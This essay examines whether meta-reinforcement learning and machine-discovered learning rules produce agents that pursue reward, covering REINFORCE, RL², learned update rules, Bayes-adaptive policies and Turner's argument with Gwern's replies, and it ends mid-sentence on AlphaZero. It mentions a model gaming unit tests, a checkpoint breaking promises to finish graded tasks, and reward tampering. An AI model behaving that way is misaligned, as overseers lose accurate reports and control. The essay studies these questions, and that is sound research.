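# Meta-reinforcement learning and machine-discovered learning rules: do automated optimizers build reward-maximizers?

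## Outer loops, inner learners and what counts as pursuing reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, its reward. Researchers usually write the learning procedure themselves. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), they leave part of that job to a second learning process, the outer loop, which runs a learner on many tasks, measures how much reward it collects and adjusts it to collect more. The result is an inner learner, which changes its own behaviour with experience. It may be a neural network that adapts to a new task through its memory while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Or it may be an update rule, a procedure that uses an agent's experience to change the agent's weights and that can also train agents the outer loop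 never used.

Meta-reinforcement learning and machine-discovered learning rules are the nearest existing cases of an automated optimizer building a learner to improve performance, so they bear on a wider argument about what trained AI systems end up pursuing. Some people expect such an optimizer to build agents that pursue reward. Others expect agents that repeat whatever worked in training, or agents with a different internal reward that happens to lead to good scores. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "pursue reward", which has several meanings and can be true of one part of a system and false of another.

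### What reward does in training

An RL task has states, actions, and a rule that gives the next state and reward after each action. In the standard definitions, set out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), a policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. An RL algorithm takes in data from the task and outputs a policy, ideally one with a high expected return. The algorithm and the policy are separate objects, though loose use of the term "the agent" can obscure the difference.

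One of the simplest such algorithms is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the change after one action is, in modern notation,

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction that moves the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The reward $r$ minus a baseline $b$, such as the average of past rewards, determines how far to move and whether to go in that direction or the opposite one, and $\alpha$ is a step size. An action becomes more likely if it earned more than the baseline and less likely if it earned less. Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that with a constant step size it equals that gradient times $\alpha$.

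His smallest example shows how little the resulting policy has to contain. An agent has two buttons, and its whole policy is one number $p$, the probability of pressing the first. With no baseline and a convenient step size, REINFORCE reduces to $\Delta p = \rho\, r\,(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 if the agent pressed the first button and 0 if it pressed the second. If $\rho$ is 0.1, $p$ starts at 0.5, and only the first button gives reward, at one point per press, then the first press of that button raises $p$ to 0.55. Pressing the second button changes nothing, because a reward of zero makes the update zero. Eventually $p$ gets close to 1.

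Training has increased expected reward, but its product is a single number, which can't contain a representation of reward. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the payoffs, the agent keeps pressing the first button even though it no longer gives a reward. With training on, the agent still recovers slowly. At $p = 0.99$, unrewarded presses don't change $p$, so the agent takes a hundred presses on average to try the other button. A large network might well come to represent reward, but the formula doesn't require it to, because reward only multiplies a weight change after the action is over.

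Williams thought "non-model-based" might be a more informative adjective for these algorithms than "simple", since they climb the gradient without estimating it or storing the data for an estimate. Researchers now contrast model-free with model-based learning. A model-free learner adjusts its behaviour, or its estimates of how good each action is, directly from the rewards it has received. A model-based learner builds a model of what its actions lead to and uses it to work out the consequences before choosing. If it learns that a road is closed, it can reroute at once, whereas a model-free learner has to reach the barrier a few times before it changes its route. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm and doesn't necessarily describe the agent it trains. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports planning inside an agent trained by a model-free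 algorithm.

### Two outer objectives

The first kind of outer loop trains one network to be the learner. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a recurrent network, meaning one with a memory that carries over from step to step. The outer loop draws a task from the task distribution (the set of training tasks, with how often each occurs), and the network plays several episodes of it. At every step the network receives the state, its own last action, the last reward and a flag for the end of an episode. Its memory survives from one episode to the next and starts afresh with each new task. Meanwhile an ordinary RL algorithm, from the same family as REINFORCE, slowly adjusts the weights $\theta$ to solve

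$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid M,\theta)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid s_0,a_0,r_0,\dots,s_t).$$

Here $M$ is a task and $\tau$ is everything that happens over all the episodes played on it. The policy depends on the history, including past rewards, and not just on the present state. The network isn't told which task it is in, so it has to infer this from the history. Duan and colleagues add that the pressure to adapt exists only as long as different tasks require different strategies, a condition that later evidence makes important.

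The second kind of outer loop leaves the agent ordinary and trains the rule that trains it. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, made the update rule a network with parameters $\eta$. The rule starts from a fresh agent $\theta_0$ and updates it $N$ times, and the outer loop solves

$$\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim p(\theta_0)}\big[G(\theta_N)\big],\qquad \theta_{i+1}=\theta_i+f_\eta(\theta_i,\text{experience}),$$

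where $G(\theta_N)$ is the expected return of the agent at the end of its lifetime. The symbol $f$ covers a very large space. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) defines an update rule as any executable mapping from an agent's parameters, some auxiliary state and its accumulated experience to a change in those parameters. REINFORCE is one point in that space, which a researcher happened to find by hand.

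Oh and colleagues searched the space with a meta-gradient, the derivative of an agent's later performance with respect to the parameters of the rule that trained it:

$$\Delta\eta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta \log \pi_{\theta_N}(a\mid s)\,G\big].$$

This is REINFORCE applied to the learning rule, with return weighting a change to the rule instead of a change to the policy. Computing that change requires backpropagating through the agent's own updates, and a whole lifetime of them does not fit in memory, so Oh and colleagues scored the rule after every short run of updates. The outer loop therefore optimizes a shorter-horizon version of the stated objective.

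*GREMLIN* (2026) follows the procedure behind DiscoRL, a machine-discovered learning rule from 2025 that can match or surpass human-designed rules on several game benchmarks, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026). In *GREMLIN*, thirty-two agents learn in parallel under the same rule. Each runs for between 100,000 and a million steps before a new agent replaces it, and averaged meta-gradients adjust the rule throughout. The experimenters then freeze the rule and use it to train new agents for four million steps.

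The two objectives also differ in when reward starts to count. *RL²* adds up reward from the first step, so reward lost while exploring lowers the total. The objective of Oh and colleagues measures only the final agent's performance. Beck and colleagues treat the starting point as the designer's choice, and note that an initial exploration period in which reward does not count allows riskier behaviour.

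Both set-ups use reward twice. The outer loop uses training reward to adjust or select the network or rule, which receives observed reward as an input and can react to it. Beck and colleagues point out that including the last reward in the agent's inputs is peculiar to meta-RL. In other problems with hidden information, the agent's observations leave it out, but in meta-RL the reward function is part of what the agent has to discover. The two-button agent had a training reward but no observed reward. In *RL²* and in the work of Oh and colleagues, the two rewards are the same number, but an experimenter can choose to feed in one number and score by another.

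### Three levels

Reward pursuit could therefore occur in the outer loop, in the update rule or in the finished policy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes more generally between what a system is optimized to do and what, if anything, it optimizes for. Its example is a bottle cap, which holds water in because a designer searched for an object that would, but which runs no search of its own.

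The inference from the outer loop to the rule can fail because learning from reward is only one way to score well. Suppose every training task rewards the same behaviour. A rule that ignored the reward input and pushed each agent towards that behaviour would do as well as a rule that learned from reward, so the outer loop would not favour the second. Designers can make this failure harder. The rule of Oh and colleagues never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions, so it cannot encode "turn left". It receives only the probability of the action taken, the reward, an end-of-episode flag, the discount and some predictions by the agent. The restriction on its inputs, rather than the outer objective, keeps the rule general here.

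The two-button agent already shows that a learning rule can raise expected reward without producing a policy that pursues reward. REINFORCE raises expected reward about as directly as a rule can, but the agent learns only a habit.

A lack of reward pursuit in the outer loop does not carry over to the inner learner either. REINFORCE has no model of the environment and does not plan, but if it trains a network with a memory and a reward input, the network may learn to keep track of which actions yield reward. Beck and colleagues note that the inner loop and the policy in such a network can be viewed as a single object. In the system of Oh and colleagues, the two are separate, because the learned rule takes rewards as input while the policy takes only states. That agent therefore learns from reward only while the rule is running.

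### A ladder with a test for each rung

The lowest level is reward-responsive behaviour, which means adjusting to observed reward in a way that raises later reward. The test is to change the source of reward partway through a task, with the agent's weights frozen, and see whether the agent moves to the new source. The change must not follow a schedule from the training tasks, or an agent that had only learned when to switch would pass. Even a policy that estimates nothing will often pass if it repeats its last action when that action was rewarded and switches when it was not.

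Explicit reward pursuit further requires that the agent choose actions using an internal estimate of the reward they will bring. Behaviour alone cannot establish this. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about optimizers in general, which they define by internal structure. A tester has to find a quantity inside the network that tracks expected reward, alter it, and check that the choice of action changes to match. The alteration is necessary because a network can carry information that it does not use. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of this kind on planned routes rather than reward estimates. Changing the agent's internal representation of certain squares could steer it onto the longer of two paths. Weak interventions did little, and overly strong ones pushed the network's activity outside its normal range and worked less well,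 so a failed test is only limited evidence that the network does not use the altered quantity.

The third rung comes from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. Turner's example is receiving the reward for eating pizza without eating any. For a network that learns in context, the test could be a choice between completing the task without reward and raising the number at its reward input while leaving the task undone.

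An agent can pass a higher test on the ladder without passing every test below it. Turner says that a reward optimizer need not contain an explicit representation of reward, so an agent could pass the third test and fail the second. An agent could also steer by an accurate internal estimate of reward but never have met a case where reward and the task diverge, so we wouldn't know which it would choose. The third test can't be applied to some tasks. In a bandit problem, where the agent picks among several levers with unknown payouts, collecting reward is the task, so no result on bandits can show that an agent would prefer reward to the task.

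Current tests on language models don't fit these rungs entirely neatly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. When the model was a late checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 training run, without safety training, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader drive behaviour, which puts it near the second rung. It falls short of Turner's test because, in the 87% case, the grader supposedly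 rewarded completing the task.

An agent can also earn full training reward without being on any of the rungs, by learning a shortcut. A shortcut is behaviour that earns reward through some regularity of the training tasks and fails when that regularity is absent. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the red objects. Højmark and colleagues cite a real case of an agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. During training, such an agent scores the same as one that tracks reward, so the outer loop cannot distinguish them. The difference shows only on a task that breaks the regularity.

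All the outer loops above evaluate what they produce only by return. In the systems researchers have examined, does this criterion produce shortcuts, agents that respond to reward, agents that choose actions using an estimate of reward, or agents that would abandon the task if they could get the reward without it?

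## The case that outer loops build reward-maximizers

The two-button agent showed that REINFORCE can raise expected reward while producing only a habit. Those who think outer loops build reward-maximizers accept this, but argue that the result depends on the network and the training tasks. If the network can represent a learning algorithm and the tasks reward learning, an inner algorithm that tracks where reward comes from and pursues it will score higher than a habit. A model-free outer loop can find such an algorithm without containing anything like it.

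Evolution is the usual analogy. Natural selection can't plan, yet it produced people who can work out a winning line in a game of Go. This proves that an outer process can build a planner without planning itself. Evolution is weaker evidence about what the planner will aim at, since people spend much of their lives on things that don't help spread their genes.

### A bandit whose arms swap

The central example is a bandit with two arms, one good and one poor. An experimenter trains two networks on it with REINFORCE. One has no memory and no inputs, so it behaves like the two-button agent. If the left arm is the good one during training, the network keeps pulling left after the payoffs swap, and further training only slowly shifts it to the right arm.

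The other network is recurrent, receives its own past actions and rewards, and is trained on tasks that include swaps. After a swap, with its weights frozen, it pulls the old arm a few times, gets little or no reward, and switches to the other arm. The same algorithm trained both networks, and the difference in behavior depends on the memory, the reward input and the swaps in training together. A recurrent network trained only with a good left arm would learn just to pull left. This dependence on the training tasks is the condition Duan and colleagues attached to *RL²*.

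Suppose the good arm gives one point on 80% of pulls and the other arm on 20%, and the arms have a 2% chance of swapping after each pull. They would then swap every 50 pulls on average, and an agent with a habit as strong as the two-button agent's would often keep pulling the same arm after a swap had made it the worse one.

### The odds calculation

Let $g$ be the learner's probability that the arm it is pulling is the good one. An unrewarded pull has a 20% chance if the arm is good and an 80% chance if it is poor, so each failure divides the odds $g/(1-g)$ by four. Each reward multiplies them by four. The learner then allows for a possible swap before the next pull:

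$$g \leftarrow 0.98\,g + 0.02\,(1-g).$$

After a long run of rewards, before the failures start, $g$ levels off at 97.4%, or odds of about 37 to 1. It can't go higher because the arms might have swapped since the last pull.

| Failures in a row | Odds that the arm is good, after the failure | Probability, after allowing for a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 97.4% |
| 1 | 9.2 to 1 | 88.6% |
| 2 | 1.9 to 1 | 65.3% |
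| 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 32.7% |

After the third failure, the other arm is the better bet, so a greedy learner, which always pulls the arm more likely to give a reward, switches. In most bandits, greed loses reward because a learner sometimes has to pull a doubtful arm to find out about it. In this bandit, a reward on the left arm is exactly as good evidence as a failure on the right, so the learner gets the same information whichever arm it pulls, and the greedy Bayesian learner is the best possible one.

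The number of failures it takes to make the learner switch depends on its recent results and on how often the arms swap. Just after switching, the learner is only 67% sure of the new arm, so a single failure there sends it back. If swaps came once in a thousand pulls instead of once in fifty, it would take five failures in a row to make it switch, instead of three. If the arms never swapped, a learner that began at even odds and then saw thirty rewards in a row would need thirty failures to return to even odds. A network that switches after three failures has therefore learned something about how often the training tasks changed, and stores it in its frozen weights.

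An outer loop that adjusts networks by their return can raise that return a good deal by replacing a fixed habit with a rule that responds to reward. Always pulling left is rewarded on 50% of pulls in the long run. Repeating the last action if it was rewarded and switching if it wasn't raises this to 67.3%. A learner that always knew the good arm would get 80%. The greedy Bayesian learner gets at least 73.8%, because a crude counter that switches after three straight failures gets that much and no rule can beat the Bayesian one.

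### Why the best policy behaves like a Bayesian

The bandit is one case of a general result, which Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out for networks with memory. Let $\theta$ stand for the hidden facts of a task, such as which arm is good at each moment, and $P(\theta)$ for how often training produces them. The history $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and $o_t$ is what it sees after action $a_t$, reward included. The outer loop looks for the policy with the highest

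$$J(\pi)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\pi,\theta)\,R(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a complete run on one task and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward in it.

The policy sees the history but not $\theta$. Its action probabilities are therefore the same whatever the task, and they factor out of the sum over tasks. From the policy's side, the next observation then arrives with probability

$$P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid\theta,h_t,a_t),$$

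$$P(\theta\mid h_{t+1})\;\propto\;P(\theta\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid\theta,h_t,a_t).$$

The second line is Bayes' rule, with the task distribution as the prior. Nobody has to program it in. Among all training runs that begin with a particular history, the fraction with each task equals that task's posterior probability given the history. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, and a network that fits the data well learns the filtering too.

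The best action follows by working backwards from the last step of the task:

$$Q^*(h,a)=\sum_o P(o\mid h,a)\Big[r+\max_{a'}Q^*(hao,a')\Big].$$

Here $hao$ is the history extended by the action and its result. A policy that always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ maximizes $J$, and any policy that maximizes $J$ must pick such an action at every history it has a positive chance of reaching. Such a policy is Bayes-adaptive. It behaves like an agent that assigns a probability to every possible task, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions to maximize expected total reward, including later reward that depends on what it learns now.

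Beck and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the theory of problems with hidden information. They treat the identity of the task as part of a hidden state, so the best policy needs either the whole history or a summary of it, such as the posterior over tasks. According to *VariBAD* (2019), computing such a policy exactly is intractable for all but the smallest tasks. Meta-training avoids the exact calculation. The outer loop fits a network to the outcomes of very many runs, and the trained network can then respond to a history directly.

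Ortega and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to predict flips of coins with unknown bias, then examined its memory states. An ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and the number of tails so far, so heads-then-tails should leave it in the same state as tails-then-heads. The trained network's memory states formed a grid that closely resembled the ideal predictor's. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to bandits and again found a close match.

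Meta-learning may not require a designer to supply a set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that a learner with a finite memory, trained on one endless stream of data, must repeatedly return to some memory state. Each return begins a stretch of data with the same memory state but usually a different hidden state of the world. Meta-training sets up this same arrangement on purpose. They warn that what such a system learns is hard to control. If they are right, the argument applies to some systems that nobody set out to meta-train, though it shows only that the conditions for meta-learning are present, not how far a given network will exploit them.

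### What optimality leaves open

The return $J$ depends on a network only through its action probabilities, so two networks that act alike get the same score, whatever they compute internally. The result therefore can't distinguish a network that estimates expected reward from one that counts failures or has memorized a large table of responses. Ortega and colleagues are careful to write that trained strategies behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. They note that training need not find the most compact memory, and that runs from different random starting points can end up with different internal states. On the ladder of tests from the previous section, the theorem predicts reward-responsive behaviour wherever the tasks require it, but it doesn't predict explicit reward pursuit.

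The theorem also applies only if training reaches the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Whether it holds depends on the network's size and memory, the optimizer and the difficulty of the tasks. The swapped bandit is among the easiest of these tasks, so success on it is weak evidence about harder ones.

Optimality also doesn't constrain behaviour at histories that training never produces. Ortega and colleagues give the example of sequences longer than those in training, where behaviour depends on how the network happens to generalize. Beck and colleagues add that new tasks may lie outside the training distribution. An agent trained in a world where the arms never swap can be optimal by the standard of its training and still take thirty failures to switch arms.

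Another gap matters most for the phrase "reward-maximizer". The $r$ in the formula is the training reward, while the number that arrives at the network's reward input is part of $o$ and is useful only as evidence about $r$. If the experimenter had wired that input backwards throughout training, so that it read 1 after an unpaid pull and 0 after a paid one, the optimal network would seek out the arm that gave it zeros, because the outer loop scored the payoff. The theorem does not establish whether the network would pursue the number or the payoff if someone tampered with the input after training, because no training run contained that case.

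### Looking ahead

So far the learner has had to lose some reward before it changed its behaviour. If a light always marks the good arm, a network that has learned what the light means switches as soon as the light moves and earns 80%, whereas the three-failure counter loses about three points of reward at every swap. Whenever something in the environment predicts reward, an agent that can use the prediction does better than one that must lose reward before it adapts, so an outer loop that selects for return will favour agents that look ahead. On this view, backward-looking habits are an early stage that better-trained agents leave behind, at least in tasks where changes in reward can be predicted.

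A set of recent theorems gives part of this argument a firmer footing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that receive a goal as an input and succeed at a wide range of goals with several steps. They proved that anyone who can query such an agent can reconstruct the transition probabilities of its environment from its choices. The method is to offer either-or goals. The agent must show by its first action whether it will try to have a certain action lead to a certain state at most $k$ times in a series of attempts, or more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the agent changes sides gives away how likely it "thinks" the transition is. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction $\delta$, on goals with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

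$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens 80% of the time, with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimated probability is within six percentage points of the true one. Richens and colleagues also proved that no procedure can recover anything useful from agents that are only good at goals settled by the next step, so the pressure to model the world comes from long-range goals.

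Their proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and never randomizes. Neither is true of most meta-RL agents. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that do randomize and to environments they see only in part. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, needs good performance only on average, and comes closest to a claim about what is inside the agent. For a choice between two actions with success probabilities $u_L$ and $u_R$, Nayebi defines regret as the fraction of the best achievable success rate that the agent gives up, and shows that

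$$\text{regret}=w\cdot\frac{|u_L-u_R|}{\max(u_L,u_R)},$$

where $w$ is the probability of choosing the worse action. The formula can be applied to the swapping bandit. Take two histories, one after a long run of rewards on the left arm and one after a long run on the right. If both left the network's memory in the same state, it would have to act the same way after both, and its average regret over the pair would exceed a third. A network with low regret must therefore keep the two histories apart in memory. Nayebi proves more generally that tasks which mix several regimes force an agent to keep track of the current one, which is the job $g$ does in the odds calculation.

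These results support the claim that selection can produce predictive internal states, but they don't yet support the claim that it produces reward-maximizers. The environments in the proof by Richens and colleagues have no reward function, because the experimenter gives the agent its goal. The proof shows that the agent must contain information about what its actions lead to, but not whether it plans with that information. Nayebi's result covers only the distinctions that the training tasks test, so an agent that never had to tell reward apart from a reliable sign of reward doesn't need to represent the difference.

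If the light always identifies the good arm, rewards and failures add no information, and the optimal network can ignore its reward input completely. If the light stopped matching the payoffs after training, that network would follow it to the poor arm and stay there, failing the lowest test on the ladder. If the light were right only nine times out of ten, rewards would carry information again, and the best policy would combine the two. Selection for foresight can still produce a shortcut, because it favours whatever best predicts training reward, which is only sometimes the agent's own record of rewards.

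### The reply that this is ordinary adaptation

A more deflationary response is that the behaviour is real but unsurprising. According to basic RL theory, when an agent can't see everything relevant to its choice, the best policy depends on what it has observed so far. In a bandit with unknown payouts, the relevant observations are past rewards. Researchers expect RL algorithms to find good policies on easy problems, so a network trained on such bandits should learn to explore, keep track of the results and settle on the better arm. This can accurately be described either as a new learning algorithm emerging inside the network or as a policy conditioning on its observations. The policy receives reward as one more observation, like the position of a wall in a maze.

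On this account, people were mistaken to become more worried about hidden optimizers inside neural networks after seeing the experiments. If "optimizer" means a network whose weights encode a search through possible actions, good behaviour on the training tasks is almost no evidence either way, because a network could behave well without searching. If it means anything that learns quickly from experience, then every generally intelligent system trained by RL would count, because the ability to learn quickly is part of what people mean by intelligence. The claim would then be true by definition, so no experiment on bandits could make it more or less likely.

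This seems right about the evidence, and the derivation from Ortega and colleagues supports it, since optimizing the objective requires Bayes-adaptive behaviour but no particular mechanism. But the main point of the swapped bandit still holds, and the reply arguably strengthens it. If good policies in varied tasks adapt even with frozen weights, then a model-free outer loop doesn't imply that the agent will only repeat its old habits. That inference fails in a textbook case, for reasons that apply to any RL-trained system with a memory, enough capacity and tasks that differ in where the reward is.

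The word "maximizer" is harder to defend. The swapped bandit produces a network that follows the reward when it moves, which a fixed habit can't do. But to say that the network chooses by estimating reward, one has to assume that training produced an estimate rather than a rule as simple as the three-failure counter, which comes close to the optimum here. Some of the remaining dispute is about words, since people disagree on whether even AlphaZero, a Go program that searches ahead for winning moves, optimizes reward as a whole system. The rest is about whether gradient descent more readily produces a simple rule or a real estimate when both get nearly the same return.

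## The case that outer loops build whatever worked in training

The argument from optimality describes the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* starts instead with what a single reward does to a network. The reward changes the weights so that some actions become more likely in some situations, and whatever the agent later pursues must result from a long series of such changes. Turner expects a trained agent to pursue mainly the things that earned it reward, such as getting trash into a bin, and to care about reward itself only weakly, if at all.

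Turner's first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain's learning system strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it will be fun to see my friends", "the shop is nearby" and "this slice is mine". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", learning would have strengthened that thought too, and someone who often thought this way would slowly come to act for the sake of reward. Turner therefore grants that learning can produce reward-seeking, but the most direct route starts from a mind that already makes decisions by thinking about reward.

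The second example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Suppose the robot works out that the button changes its weights. Pressing it would make the robot press it more often in future, but training has never strengthened plans to change its weights, so it's unclear why the robot would press it. A robot that aims for clean floors even has a reason to leave the button alone, since it can foresee that pressing would turn it into a robot that no longer cleans. This argument requires that the robot have a settled aim before it gets near the button. If it bumped the button early in training, the update would favour button-pressing, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

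### Which computations get the credit

The essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew the claim in November 2022 because policy gradients don't do this in general. For example, REINFORCE adjusts every weight that could have made the action more likely, including weights that played no part in choosing it.

In a small model, an agent scores an action by adding up the weights of its features, and the only alternative is to do nothing, which scores zero. Throwing trash in the bin has the feature "trash ends up in the bin". If the room is blue, the action also has the feature "happens in a blue room", and if the agent can predict reward, "reward will follow". All the weights start at zero. In the simplest version of REINFORCE, each throw that earns one point raises all three weights by the same amount, $\alpha(1-p)$, where $p$ is the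 probability of throwing. The update therefore doesn't favour the bin over the reward, or either of them over the blue walls. Turner makes the same point by asking why, if we expect early training to produce thoughts about reward, we don't also expect it to produce thoughts about blue walls.

Training on varied tasks changes this. Suppose the agent trains on ten tasks, each with its own feature plus the shared feature "reward will follow". Whenever a task's own weight increases, the shared weight increases by the same amount, so the shared weight always equals the sum of the other ten. If training has gone equally far on all ten tasks, the shared feature supplies ten elevenths of the score on each. On a new, eleventh task, the ten specific weights contribute nothing, but the shared weight still pushes the agent towards whatever the agent predicts will earn reward.

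Turner allows for roughly this. In a broad curriculum, such as one that includes mazes and sonnets, many tasks might reinforce reward-based cognition while each reinforces its own skills only narrowly. This matters more here than in the essay because meta-RL uses a broad curriculum by design. But Turner adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. In the small model, all ten tasks would also share "this finishes the task", which would always have the same weight as "reward will follow".

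The model also assumes that the agent can predict reward before training starts, which a randomly initialized network can't do. A pretrained language model might be different, because its pretraining data includes a great deal of text about reward. Turner didn't analyse pretrained language models in 2022, and has since admitted overlooking that pretraining could supply thoughts about reward early enough for RL to reinforce them.

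### Selection for reward and for everything that goes with it

Turner accepts the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the red-door mazes of Hubinger and colleagues, for instance, training selects for reaching doors and for reaching red objects just as much as for getting reward.

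This is hard to dispute logically, but how much it predicts depends on how many things still accompany reward across the whole task distribution. In the bandit with swapping arms, "pull left" accompanies reward only half the time, which rules it out. Varied tasks can rule out colours, places and fixed sequences of moves in the same way. They don't rule out "finish the task" unless the designers include cases where the agent finishes the task without getting the reward, or gets the reward without finishing.

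Turner's other reply is that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who maximize it. A man could have far more descendants by donating sperm at every opportunity, but hardly any men do this. So selecting for X does not imply that we get something that optimizes X.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern uses the same history against Turner in the 2024 discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Evolution did build planners, so we also can't infer that nothing an outer algorithm builds optimizes reward just because the algorithm itself doesn't. Both objections are right, but they only refute claims about what must happen and don't show how likely gradient descent is to produce a reward-seeker.

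The analogy is also loose, because evolution selects genomes and never adjusts a brain after a decision, whereas REINFORCE adjusts the network that acted. The system of Oh and colleagues is a closer match, with the update rule corresponding to the genome and the agent it trains corresponding to the brain.

Human behaviour doesn't settle much either. Most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates a life of maximally rewarding experiences. One contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, whose neuroscience research was largely on dopamine, thinks people optimize for reward but do it badly, and that more capable reasoners will do it more strictly. Another replies that some very rational people forgo reward when it conflicts with what they hold dear. Turner thinks the best remaining evidence for reward-seeking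 agents is that some people strongly value reward, but doesn't take this as evidence that such agents are the default.

### What the 2023 restriction leaves standing

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO. Gwern objects that the thesis fails even for these methods, and cites the swapped bandit. That example shows that model-free training can build more than habits, but no bandit can test for a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

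Some RL algorithms provably converge on the best policy, but Turner also argues that these proofs give no reason to expect an agent to discover and adopt tampering with its reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of how good each state is and passes the value of a highly rewarding state back to the states that lead to it, however distant. If taking a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the finished policy would be to travel there and take it. Real agents don't explore this exhaustively, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

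That leaves the fairly modest thesis that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of RL and needs an argument. One admirer of the essay has since stressed that this thesis is fully compatible with reward-seeking. The same reader considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that gamed the unit tests meant to check its code, but is unsure how strategic such behaviour will become.

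### When an explicit maximizer would win

In a hypothetical population of a hundred stamp-collecting agents, gradient descent updates each agent every ten days, and every fifty days an outer loop copies the weights of the best fifty over the worst fifty. Someone sceptical that this produces long-run stamp maximizers would expect agents that repeat the kinds of behaviour that brought in stamps before. Some of that behaviour may have long-term benefits that no agent in the population calculated.

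An agent that rates each action by its expected number of stamps and takes the highest-rated one could still perform best. This requires that its model of the consequences is accurate, that nothing in the environment exploits the model's errors, and that no other policy is both easier to find and better with the same computation. The sceptic doubts that all three conditions hold outside toy problems. Gwern thinks they are either easy to meet or just as much of a problem for agents that don't plan.

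Accuracy matters because choosing the highest estimate tends to pick out an overestimate. If a thousand actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With two actions, the figure is about 0.6. Gwern replies that many tasks offer nothing to maximize without limit. In a T-shaped maze, for example, the agent only chooses left or right. Overestimates can even help by encouraging exploration. This reply works for mazes and two-armed bandits, but it works less well when an agent has thousands of options and its estimates are least accurate for the bad ones. Agents therefore still need accurate estimates, though how accurate depends on the task.

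The sceptic's argument from exploitation is weaker, because it gives no reason why exploitation should hurt planners more than agents that don't plan. Opponents designed to exploit the Go program KataGo have exposed errors in its judgement of positions, and the sceptic takes this as a sign that even Go is too hard for accurate estimates. Gwern answers that clever opponents can also exploit agents without planning, which tend to be more vulnerable.

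Gwern says that the original argument never mentioned a limit on computation, and that a policy that uses less computation is irrelevant if there is useful planning to be done. Model-free methods don't obviously need less, either. They often need enormous amounts of experience, and Gwern knows of no model-free Go program that matches AlphaZero or its successor MuZero.

This reply conflates the resources needed to train an agent with the calculation needed for each decision it makes afterwards. A planner may learn from fewer games and still need far more calculation per move. The recurrent networks in *RL²* have a fixed size, which fixes the amount of calculation per step, so every inner algorithm they could learn is subject to the same limit. Gradient descent also has to find the planner. Of the sceptic's requirements, this one seems to hold up best against objections.

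### Does AlphaZero optimize reward?

AlphaZero is a useful case because everyone knows how it works and people still disagree. It simulates lines of play, and at each position $s$ in a simulation it picks the move

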